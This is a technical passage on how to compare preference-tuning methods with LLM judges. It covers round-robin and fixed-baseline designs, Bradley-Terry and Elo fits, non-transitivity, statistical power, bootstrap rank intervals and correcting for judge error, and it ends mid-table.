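A panel of judges from several companies is another option. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for magistrates, four judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranked the tested models in almost the same order (coefficient of concordance 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings). If each judge had strongly favored its own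 family, the rankings should have differed more. But ranking whole models is an easier task, and four judges can share a bias that people don't have.

The safest judge comes from a developer whose models did not supply the example answers, the labels, or the training reward. Repeating the comparison with a second judge from another developer is a small expense compared with the training runs, and it shows whether the ranking of the methods depends on the judge.

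## Round robins, fixed baselines and rankings

Comparing two methods takes only one win rate, but with ten methods, experimenters have to decide which ones to compare directly. In a round robin, they compare every pair of methods. With a fixed baseline, they compare each method only to one shared reference model, such as the SFT model that all the methods started from, or GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

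### What each design costs

A round robin of $k$ methods has $k(k-1)/2$ pairings, so ten methods make 45. Judging each pairing on 500 prompts in both answer orders takes 45 × 500 × 2 = 45,000 judge calls. Comparing the same ten methods with one outside baseline takes 10 × 500 × 2 = 10,000. An eleventh method would add 10,000 calls to the round robin and 1,000 to the fixed-baseline comparison.

Unlike a pairwise LLM judge, a reward model scores each answer only once, so ten methods need 5,000 scores on 500 prompts. Comparing these scores gives the win rates for all 45 pairs of methods, so there is little reason to report reward win rates against only a single baseline.

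### Fitting strengths to a win table

The Bradley-Terry model, which reward models apply to answers, works for whole methods too. Each method $i$ gets a log-strength $s_i$, and the chance that it beats method $j$ on a prompt is $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$. If $W_{ij}$ is the number of prompts on which $i$ beat $j$, the likelihood of the whole win table and its logarithm are

$$L(s) = \prod_{i \neq j} \sigma(s_i - s_j)^{W_{ij}}, \qquad \ln L(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} \ln \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

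Fitting the model means finding the log-strengths that maximize this. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side.

The difference between two log-strengths is the log-odds of winning. A lead of 0.405 means odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60 percent win rate. As with rewards, only the differences matter, so one log-strength has to be fixed, for example by setting the SFT model to zero. Many leaderboards convert the results to Elo, the rating scale used in chess:

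$$\text{Elo}_i = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\, s_i + \text{constant} \approx 173.7\, s_i + \text{constant}$$

On this scale, a lead of 100 points means a 64 percent win rate, and 400 points means 91 percent.

The best fit makes each method's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. In a complete round robin with the same number of prompts in every pairing, it therefore ranks methods in the same order as their average win rates. The fit also provides a scale, a prediction for every pairing, and a fair way to rank methods that faced different opponents.

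*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) contains a complete table to try this on. The experimenters tuned a 770-million-parameter summarization model with six online methods. SLiC is a relative of DPO with a different loss, and RL is a plain policy-gradient method with a reward model. Nash-MD-PG trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the SFT model, and IPO-MD combines IPO's loss with answers sampled from such a mixture. They trained every method except RL with three seeds, and PaLM 2 judged 2,000 prompts for each pairing of seeds. The average win rates of row against column, in percent, are below. The last column comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the table, with RL at zero and rounding to the nearest 10:

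| | IPO | IPO-MD | SLiC | DPO | Nash-MD-PG | RL | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IPO** | – | 51.5 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 79.1 | 240 |
| **IPO-MD** | 48.5 | – | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 77.8 | 230 |
| **SLiC** | 39.2 | 40.6 | – | 50.7 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 170 |
| **DPO** | 39.2 | 40.0 | 49.3 | – | 52.0 | 72.7 | 170 |
| **Nash-MD-PG** | 37.9 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 48.0 | – | 72.9 | 160 |
| **RL** | 20.9 | 22.2 | 27.2 | 27.3 | 27.1 | – | 0 |

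Five fitted differences in strength reproduce all 15 results to within two percentage points. Results often varied more than that between seeds (IPO's win rate over DPO had a standard deviation of 3.8 points). For these methods and this judge, a single scale of strength describes the results well. The top two methods are practically tied, as are the next three.

Some researchers instead update Elo ratings after each match, as chess federations do. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, describes both approaches. In the sequential version, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The order of the matches therefore affects the ratings. If two methods start level, each wins once, and a match can change each rating by at most 16 points, the method that won last finishes about 0.7 points ahead.

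This makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes over time, but a tuned model does not change between matches. *FaST* (2025), a paper on personalized preference tuning, reduced the effect of match order in a round robin of 15 approaches by averaging the ratings over 25 random orders. A direct Bradley-Terry fit, as in *CodeClash* (2025), a tournament of coding models, does not depend on match order.

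### When one scale doesn't fit

Suppose a judge prefers method A to B on 60 percent of prompts, B to C on 60 percent, and A to C on 55 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each 60 percent result implies a log-strength lead of 0.405, which puts A ahead of C by 0.811. A should then beat C on 69 percent of prompts, 14 points more than the observed 55 percent.

If C is the fixed baseline, B ranks first with a 60 percent win rate and A second with 55, although A beat B in their direct match. A fit to all three results puts A first, with each method 35 Elo points ahead of the next. That order is reasonable because A beat both B and C, but the ratings describe none of the matches well. The fitted win rates are 55 percent for A over B, 55 for B over C and 60 for A over C, each five points off the observed rate.

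This is a mild case of non-transitivity. In a severe case, C would beat A and the results would form a cycle. Only a round robin can reveal either, because a fixed-baseline comparison has as many strengths to fit as results, so its fit is always perfect.

Cycles don't require an inconsistent evaluator. A reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't produce a cycle on a single prompt, but its win rates can still form one:

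| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A's answer | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward of B's answer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward of C's answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Method A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the pairwise results form a cycle. Average rewards can never form a cycle, and here all three methods average 2. Pairwise cycles can happen when methods have different specialties, such as when one writes better code and another writes better letters.

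### Twenty models and twenty baselines

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They took the stored AlpacaEval answers of 20 models, from GPT-4o down to Vicuna 13B, and used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. The judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to the two answers. Comparing all 190 pairs of models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts this way takes about 612,000 calls per judge.

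They measured non-transitivity in two ways. The simpler measure takes three models and counts the prompts on which the judge's three preferences contradict each other. An average probability between 47.5 and 52.5 percent counts as a tie. Preferring A to B and B to C but calling A and C a tie also counts as a contradiction. The other measure uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each preference from the other two, then calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual preferences, which is zero when they match.

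These are the shares of prompts with contradictions, in percent, for four trios of models. Xu and colleagues also repeated the count without the tie range, which leaves almost nothing but true cycles:

| Gaps within the trio | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie range | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, then small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
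| Small, then large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Both small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, contradictions were most common in the trio of similar models. The divergence measure was also higher for that trio, at 0.143, than for the trio with large gaps between models, at 0.112. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the measure stayed near 0.26 for all four trios.

The figures with the tie range overstate the problem, because small differences can add up. If A beats B 52 percent of the time and B beats C 52 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 54 percent of the time. These three numbers fit one scale, but the rule counts them as two ties and a win, and therefore as a contradiction. True cycles were rare in these trios. GPT-4 Turbo never produced them on more than 3 percent of prompts, while a judge that flipped a coin would produce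 them on 25 percent.

Position bias accounts for most of the contradictions. Xu and colleagues split the prompts by whether swapping the order of the answers reversed any of the three preferences. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than 96 percent of prompts had a reversal. For GPT-4 Turbo and the trio of similar models, 588 prompts had a reversal, and 67 of those contained a contradiction, compared with one of the 217 prompts without a reversal. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the sole cause and that the judge's reasoning is itself non-transitive, which may be true, but a single prompt is weak evidence for it.

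Asking in both orders instead of a random order reduced GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44 percent but slightly increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before choosing made its preferences less dependent on position, but the number of contradictory prompts in the similar trio rose from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist without asking for reasoning left that number almost unchanged at 64.

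The contradictions on single prompts mostly disappeared in the average win rates. There were no cycles among the 20 models, except for one that appeared when Xu and colleagues used only one judge call per comparison, with the responses in random order. Smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was level with GPT-4o, so it should have had the same win rate against Claude, but it won 72 percent of the time.

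Misfits of this size are enough to change a ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only four models held the same rank in all of them. On average, 61 percent of the models had the same rank in any two rankings. Xu and colleagues attribute the changes in rank to non-transitivity, but some must be due to chance. Two equally strong models would swap places from one baseline to the next even with a perfectly consistent judge, because 805 prompts can't separate them.

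A round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit agreed better with people. As the reference ranking, Xu and colleagues used a version of Chatbot Arena that adjusts for style:

| | Spearman (%) | Kendall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4 | 63.2 |
| Round robin | 85.4 | 68.4 |
| Fixed baseline, length-controlled | 95.0 | 82.1 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 96.4 | 86.3 |

Both are rank correlations. Kendall's is easier to interpret because it depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order. With length control, the fixed-baseline ranking ordered 17 of the 190 pairs differently from the human ranking, and the round-robin ranking ordered 13 differently. The round robin's improvement is real but small, and adjusting for length improved agreement far more. More opponents don't help if the judge overrates the same model's answers every time. Without length control,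 for example, Yi 34B came eighth in the round robin but 17th in the human ranking.

These results may not carry over to a comparison of preference-tuning methods. The judges date from 2023, and current ones should show less position bias, which caused most of the contradictions. The models compared were general models from many developers, whereas models tuned from the same SFT model are likely to perform similarly. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, compared several loss functions from the same SFT model and found that they performed mostly alike. Xu and colleagues found the most non-transitivity among models that were close in performance.

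### A cheaper schedule

Xu and colleagues also propose a schedule that skips most of the pairings. They call it SWIM, for Swiss-wise iterative matchmaking, after the Swiss system in chess, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. It adds the methods one at a time:

1. The new method plays a randomly chosen method that is already in the ranking, on every prompt.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the results so far gives the new method a provisional strength.
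3. It then plays the method closest to it in strength among those it hasn't met, and the fit is repeated.
4. It stops after about $\log_2 M$ matches, where $M$ is the number of methods already in the ranking.

The schedule compares a method with one in the middle of the ranking and then with closer ones, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle and narrowing the search. If a method clearly beats one in the middle, comparing it with the bottom one adds little information. The schedule needs 65 pairings for 20 models, instead of the 190 in a full round robin. For ten methods it needs 22 instead of 45, which at 1,000 judge calls per pairing reduces the total from 45,000 calls to 22,000.

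In tests by Xu and colleagues, the schedule's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the full round robin's did, though they didn't test the schedule with length control. Under the schedule, strong methods are mostly compared with each other, so average win rates aren't comparable and the ranking has to come from the fitted model. Some pairs are also never compared, so the model may fit them badly without anyone noticing. With five methods, the schedule saves only four of the ten pairings, and the full round robin is the better choice.

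### Two round robins of tuning methods

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared tuned models both with GPT-4 as a fixed baseline and with each other in a round robin. They tuned SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B with their own methods, RDPO and ML-RDPO, and with rivals such as DPO, IPO and SimPO. RDPO and ML-RDPO extend DPO with ratings of how much better the preferred answer is.

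For Zephyr, they tried five settings of each new method on AlpacaEval:

| Zephyr 7B model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ML-RDPO, best setting | 23.45 |
| RDPO, best setting | 23.38 |
| SFT | 15.11 |
| RDPO, worst setting | 11.68 |
| ML-RDPO, worst setting | 2.43 |

The paper labels these as win rates against the SFT model. But the SFT model would score about 50 percent against itself, so the opponent was presumably GPT-4. The best versions of the two methods perform equally well against that baseline. In the round robin, ML-RDPO generally had higher win rates on Zephyr and Mistral, while RDPO did slightly better on Llama. RDPO had a high win rate against every rival method on all three models.

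Viano and colleagues judged each pair of models in two independent runs, so opposite cells in their round-robin grids don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose one run gives RDPO 54 percent against DPO and the other gives DPO 49 percent against RDPO. These add up to 103, and averaging the two runs puts RDPO at (54 + 51)/2 = 52.5 percent. If the row method's answer always came first, the extra three points would also be a sign of position bias. Dropping the second run would make opposite cells add up to 100 percent, but it would discard half the data and the only visible sign of the judge's inconsistency.

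When both cells for a pair of methods come from the same judgments, they must add up to 100 (with ties split), so a reader can use the sum to catch errors. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), one table has RPO (unrelated to the RPO of Sun and colleagues) beating DPO 57.81 percent of the time, and DPO beating RPO 78.75 percent of the time. Two figures in the DPO row were evidently swapped. With the row corrected, RPO beats the SFT model in 83.75 percent of comparisons and DPO beats it in 78.75 percent. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that RPO beats DPO 58.2 percent of the time, very close to the reported 57.81 percent.

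The fit isn't always so good. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) compares its own method, EGPO, with five others, all tuned from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The evaluator was another small Gemma model, trained to read two answers and choose one. It also supplied the preferences for training, which makes it a gold evaluator. The table takes each method's better checkpoint against the SFT model and adds its average win rate against the other five methods, in percent:

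| Method | Against SFT | Average against the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4 | 60.4 |
| Nash-MD | 72.9 | 55.8 |
| Online IPO 1 | 72.8 | 52.3 |
| MPO | 71.9 | 56.5 |
| Online IPO 2 | 66.8 | 43.7 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2 | 31.3 |

MPO's results follow the same pattern as the A, B and C example, with smaller gaps. MPO ranks fourth when the SFT model is the baseline and second in the round robin. It beat Nash-MD in 52.7 percent of their direct comparisons, more than the 48.7 percent predicted from their results against SFT. The paper reports two checkpoints per method, and MPO won all four pairings with Nash-MD, though the smallest margin was 0.8 points.

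### What a ranking depends on

A method's average win rate depends on which other methods it is compared with. In the PaLM 2 table, DPO wins 51 percent of its comparisons on average, but 45 percent when RL, the weakest method, is excluded, even though DPO's answers are the same. Comparing averages from different papers is therefore of little use. Differences in Bradley-Terry scores are more stable if that model fits well, because the fit accounts for the opponents' strength.

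If the model fits badly, the order of two contenders can depend on which others are included. MPO did better than Nash-MD against strong opponents such as online IPO 1 and EGPO, and worse against the weak ones. With all seven models in the round robin, including SFT, MPO's average is half a point higher than Nash-MD's. Without EGPO and online IPO 1, Nash-MD leads by about a tenth of a point. Both margins are tiny, but larger ones can also reverse, for instance if somebody enters five near-copies of a method that one contender beats. Contenders should therefore be chosen before anyone sees the results, with one entry per method.

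A single ranking also hides how the order changes with the base model and the kind of prompt. When Viano and colleagues repeated their round robin with SmolLM2, a family of very small models, RDPO came third at 135 million parameters and clearly first at 1.7 billion. Similarly, a method that wins 65 percent of coding prompts and 35 percent of writing prompts can rank level with one that wins half of each, even though the first is better at coding and the second at writing.

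Some researchers take non-transitivity as a reason to change the goal of training. If no single scale fits people's preferences, the "best" policy can mean one that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Nash-MD and EGPO both aim for this. For the same reason, any ranking could also list each method's worst result against a rival. In the PaLM 2 table, IPO is the only method that doesn't lose to any other, and its worst result is a 51.5 percent win rate.

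### When a fixed baseline is enough

Often the question is about the baseline itself, and a round robin would add little to the answer. A team that wants to know whether a new method beats its current model needs one comparison and no ranking. For example, *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) trains policies to cope with uncertain preferences. To check that this hadn't made the policies too cautious, the paper compares them with a Nash-MD baseline on 1,000 prompts, using three open models as judges.

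A fixed baseline is also the only practical choice for searching through settings. The search behind the PaLM 2 table covered 525 candidates, with checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps up to 30,000 for five values of the penalty coefficient and, for two of the methods, two values of a mixing parameter. A round robin among them would have required 137,550 pairings, so the experimenters compared each candidate with one fixed RL checkpoint, then ran the round robin with only the best setting of each method. They therefore chose the settings for every method except RL by how well they beat RL, which may exaggerate RL's last place.

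The baseline should be close in strength to the methods being compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a round robin of 14 policies in which the SFT model won only 1 percent of its comparisons with an RLHF model. Against a baseline that weak, two methods that win 99.0 and 98.5 percent of the time differ by only ten prompts in 2,000, even though the Bradley-Terry model implies that the better one would win 60 percent of their direct comparisons.

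Small errors in win rates near 100 percent therefore become large errors in the ranking. *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) reported that its method, SPO, beat the SFT model 95.15 percent of the time, compared with 91.70 percent for DPO. Those figures imply that SPO should beat DPO 64 percent of the time, but it won 56.5 percent of their direct comparisons. The estimate from the baseline had the right method first, but its Elo lead was 100 points, more than double the 45 points from the direct comparison.

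A second baseline can show that a ranking is in doubt when one baseline alone would not. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tuned Mistral 7B in three rounds and compared each round's model with both GPT-4o and an older GPT-4. The third round's length-controlled win rate was higher than the second's against GPT-4o but slightly lower against the older model (38.20 percent versus 38.67 percent). Each figure comes from a single run, so the reversal may be noise.

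For ten methods, a sensible compromise is to rank them all against one baseline of similar strength and then play the top three against each other. With 500 prompts in both orders, this takes 13,000 judge calls instead of the 45,000 for a full round robin. The direct comparisons then cover the methods whose order is closest and matters most, but they can leave out a method like MPO if it ranks just below the cutoff. If the budget allows, the full round robin is better, and the paper should print the whole grid beside the fitted ratings.

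## How large a difference must be to count

Two equally good methods rarely win exactly half of their comparisons each. On 200 prompts without ties, one of them will win 57 percent or more by chance about one time in twenty. Many leads in published win tables are smaller than that. Whether such a lead would appear again if the experiment were repeated depends on whether the repeat changes only the prompts or also the judge and the trained models.

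### Where the variation comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Comparing trained models with a judge adds three more sources:

| Source | In the usual confidence interval? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
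| Choice of test prompts | yes | more prompts |
| Sampled answers | yes | more prompts, or several answers to each |
| Randomness in the judge's verdicts | yes | more prompts, or repeated verdicts |
| Choice of judge and instructions | no | several judges and wordings |
| Training seed | no | more training runs |

The first three vary from prompt to prompt, so they add to the spread of the verdicts, which the usual formula measures. The judge and the trained model stay the same throughout the test. If a training run happens to turn out well, the win rate rises on all kinds of prompts. Adding prompts then makes the estimate for that one model more precise, but gives no information about how another training run with the same method would turn out.

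In the round robin that PaLM 2 judged, IPO's win rate over DPO had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across training seeds. Testing on a sample of 2,000 prompts would alone produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. Subtracting that variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of about 3.6 points from training. With one run of each method, the 95 percent margin of error is about ±7.4 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it to ±7.2, while three runs of each method would reduce it to about ±4.7. These figures are rough, because three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

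Testing one trained model repeatedly doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. *dFlowGRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for image-generating models, reports nearly identical scores from three evaluation seeds, but they all come from one training run because retraining cost too much. Two training runs can also mislead. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2 percent overall, while two KTO runs scored 47.8 and 50.3 percent. On one group of 200 questions, the KTO runs differed by 6.5 points.

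Using the same seeds for both methods can make the difference between them less noisy. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained GRPO and a variant of it on the same three seeds. On the smaller model, each method's score had a standard deviation of about half a point, but the variant's lead varied less, at 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points.

The choice of judge has the same effect as the training seed. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models score 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches with five wordings of the instructions. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. With 100 matches, the usual 95 percent interval from a single combination contained the target about 95 percent of the time. With 2,000 matches, it did so only 78 percent of the time, because the interval had narrowed around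 one judge's average.

On a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 44 percent of the variance to differences between judges and less than half a percent to the wording of the prompt. Some of the variance between judges would cancel in a head-to-head comparison, because a strict judge gives both methods lower scores, but a judge's bias toward one method's style would remain.

### The standard error of a win rate

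For a win rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts without ties, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a win rate $p$ of 50 percent on 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about ±7 points. Ties make the margin smaller. If each tie counts as half a win and ties make up a share $t$ of the prompts, the variance per prompt falls from $p(1-p)$ to $p(1-p) - t/4$. With 40 percent ties, the margin falls to ±5.4 points.

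Planning a test also requires a decision about power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the true win rate is 52 percent. For an 80 percent chance that the result will be significantly above 50, the true rate has to lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors above 50. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} = 4{,}900$$

| True win rate (%) | Prompts needed for 80 percent power |
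|---|---|
| 51 | 19,600 |
| 52 | 4,900 |
| 55 | 780 |
| 60 | 200 |

With 200 prompts, a method whose true win rate is 52 percent would produce a significant result about 9 percent of the time. Any significant result favoring the better method would show a win rate of at least 57 percent, so the published figure would exaggerate its advantage over an even split more than threefold.

A comparison of two win rates against a shared baseline needs a different calculation. In the sweep by Spangher and colleagues, GRPO beat the SFT model on 75 percent of 200 summaries and online DPO on 69 percent. If the two results were independent, the margin on the six-point gap would be ±8.8 points. But both methods answered the same prompts and faced the same baseline answers, so they probably won many of the same comparisons. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference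 on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' results. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the margin would be ±6.2 points, and GRPO's lead would still be slightly smaller than that.

### Several verdicts on one prompt

Asking the judge in both orders on 200 prompts gives 400 verdicts, but the two verdicts on each prompt are not independent. If the judge always picks the same answer in both orders, the second verdict adds no information and the margin is still ±7 points, whereas putting 400 into the formula would give ±4.9. If the judge always picks the first answer it sees, every prompt splits evenly and the win rate is always exactly 50 percent, so the formula overstates its variation.

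Sampling several answers per prompt adds information, but less than the same number of new prompts would. Miller works through a case that carries over to win rates. Suppose method A's chance of winning is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across prompts. With four independent pairs of answers to each of 200 prompts, the correct margin is ±4.9 points. Treating the 800 verdicts as independent wrongly gives ±3.5. The margin can't fall below ±4.0 however many answers are sampled, because there are still only 200 prompts.

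The simplest remedy is to average the verdicts on each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. If prompts come in groups, such as several questions about one document, the average is taken over each group instead. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements these calculations.

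Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model under test and can turn small differences between prompts into all-or-nothing ones. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to 0 triples the part of the variance that sampling more answers per prompt can't remove.

### Resampling the prompts

Formulas become awkward for a full win table with ties, two orders and a Bradley-Terry fit. The bootstrap handles all of these by imitating a repeat of the test with new prompts:

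1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep everything that belongs to each drawn prompt together, including all the methods' answers and the verdicts in both orders.
3. Recalculate the win table, refit the strengths and rank the methods.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
5. For each win rate, strength and rank, take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

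If GRPO comes first in 620 of 1,000 resamples, second in 330 and third in 50, the 95 percent interval for its rank runs from first to third. Resampling single verdicts instead of prompts would again wrongly treat the verdicts as independent. The bootstrap also holds the trained models and the judge fixed, so its intervals, like the formula's, omit variation from both.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) builds rank intervals from pairwise tests. A method's best possible rank is one more than the number of methods significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of methods minus the number significantly worse than it. For example, if DPO is one of four methods, and one of the others significantly beats it but it significantly beats none, its rank is between second and fourth.

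### Many comparisons at once

Comparing every pair of methods takes six tests for four methods and 45 for ten. If all the methods were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" result at the 5 percent level would be 26 percent with six tests and 90 percent with 45. These figures are approximate because the tests are not independent: each method's answers are used in several of them.

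The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests:

| Methods | Tests | p-value threshold | Lead needed on 500 prompts (points above 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 7.3 |

The correction mattered in Li's experiment, where ORPO's lead over DPO had a p-value of 0.013, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. A p-value is the chance of a lead at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two methods were equal.

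Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's but is less strict. It compares the smallest of six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first three are significant under Holm.

Another way to set the intervals is with the bootstrap, as *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) does. For each resample, it finds the pair whose result moved furthest from its observed value, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest movements replaces 1.96 in all the intervals. Because this method accounts for the overlap between tests, its intervals are usually slightly narrower than Bonferroni's.

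### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the target has been the judge's own preference. To estimate what people prefer, suppose they favor method A on a share $t$ of the prompts, and the judge matches them with probability $a$ whichever method they favor. The judge picks A either correctly, on a share $ta$, or by mistake, on a share $(1-t)(1-a)$. The observed win rate is therefore

$$o = ta + (1-t)(1-a) = (1-a) + t(2a-1)$$

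and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{o-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

With $a = 0.7$, an observed win rate of 55 percent becomes (0.55 − 0.30)/0.40 = 62.5 percent. An accuracy of 0.7 is realistic, since GPT-5.2 matched 68 percent of about 55,000 human preferences in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026).

Dividing by 0.4 also makes the standard error 2.5 times as large. On 200 prompts, the result is 62.5 percent with a margin of about ±17 points. The correction never turns an insignificant lead into a significant one, because it multiplies the estimate's distance from 50 percent and the standard error by the same factor. Detecting a true 52 percent with this judge would take 6.25 (2.5²) times as many prompts, or about 31,000 in total.

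All of this fails if the judge's mistakes favor one method. Suppose people are evenly split, and the judge agrees with them on 80 percent of the prompts where they prefer A but only 60 percent of those where they prefer B. Its accuracy is still 70 percent. It picks A on 60 percent of the prompts, and the formula changes this to 75 percent, further from the true 50 percent. If every mistake favored A at the same accuracy, the formula would give 125 percent.

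Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a version with two separate accuracies, $q_1$ when people prefer A and $q_0$ when they prefer B:

$$t = \frac{o+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example this gives (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/0.4 = 50 percent, the correct win rate. But both accuracies are estimates from human labels, and errors in those estimates widen the interval. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to six Chatbot Arena models, the 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

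A team with human labels could also ignore the judge and calculate the win rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the labels do. If the two methods are evenly matched and the judge is equally accurate whichever method gave the better response, the judge must be right more than about 85 percent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

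### Calibrating with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines both sources without this drawback. People label a random sample of the prompts, the judge labels all of them, and the estimate is

$$\hat t = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all prompts} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. Suppose the judge prefers A on 60 percent of 5,000 prompts. On a sample of 300, people prefer A 50 percent of the time and the judge 61 percent. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the estimate is 50 + 0.4 × (60 − 61) = 49.6 percent. The judge's bias toward A cancels because it affects both of the judge's rates.

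A weak judge adds only modest precision. If two methods are evenly matched and the judge is right 70 percent of the time whichever method humans prefer, 300 human labels give at most the precision of about 360, however many prompts the judge labels. At 85 percent accuracy, the limit is about 590. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to whole rankings, including cases where the choice of which models to compare next depends on earlier results.

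For judges that give grades, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) fits a curve that predicts a better evaluator's grade from the judge's grade and, optionally, the answer's length. The method was tested on 4,961 Arena prompts with five policies, using GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 as the better evaluator. The usual 95 percent intervals computed from the raw grades never contained the true average. When the grades were calibrated with the curve, and a bootstrap refitted the curve in every resample, about 95 percent of the intervals contained it.

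The improvement in ranking was much smaller. Raw grades ranked 90.9 percent of the policy pairs correctly, and calibrated grades ranked 94.4 percent correctly. A judge that grades every policy too generously gets every average wrong but can still rank the policies correctly.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the curve on 50 to 200 labeled answers from each policy. If the curve's predictions are too high or too low on average, it doesn't suit that policy. Three of the four policies they checked passed. The fourth, which gave deliberately unhelpful answers, failed because the curve overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

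Skipping that check can reverse a result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark answers to exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, Mistral Large was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. For the same reason, a correction that worked for PPO against DPO shouldn't be assumed to work for PPO against KTO.

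### Rankings that depend on a few verdicts

Another check is to ask how many verdicts somebody would have to remove to change the winner. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the change. These are the smallest removals they found that changed the first place:

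| Data | Judge | Verdicts removed | Share (%) |
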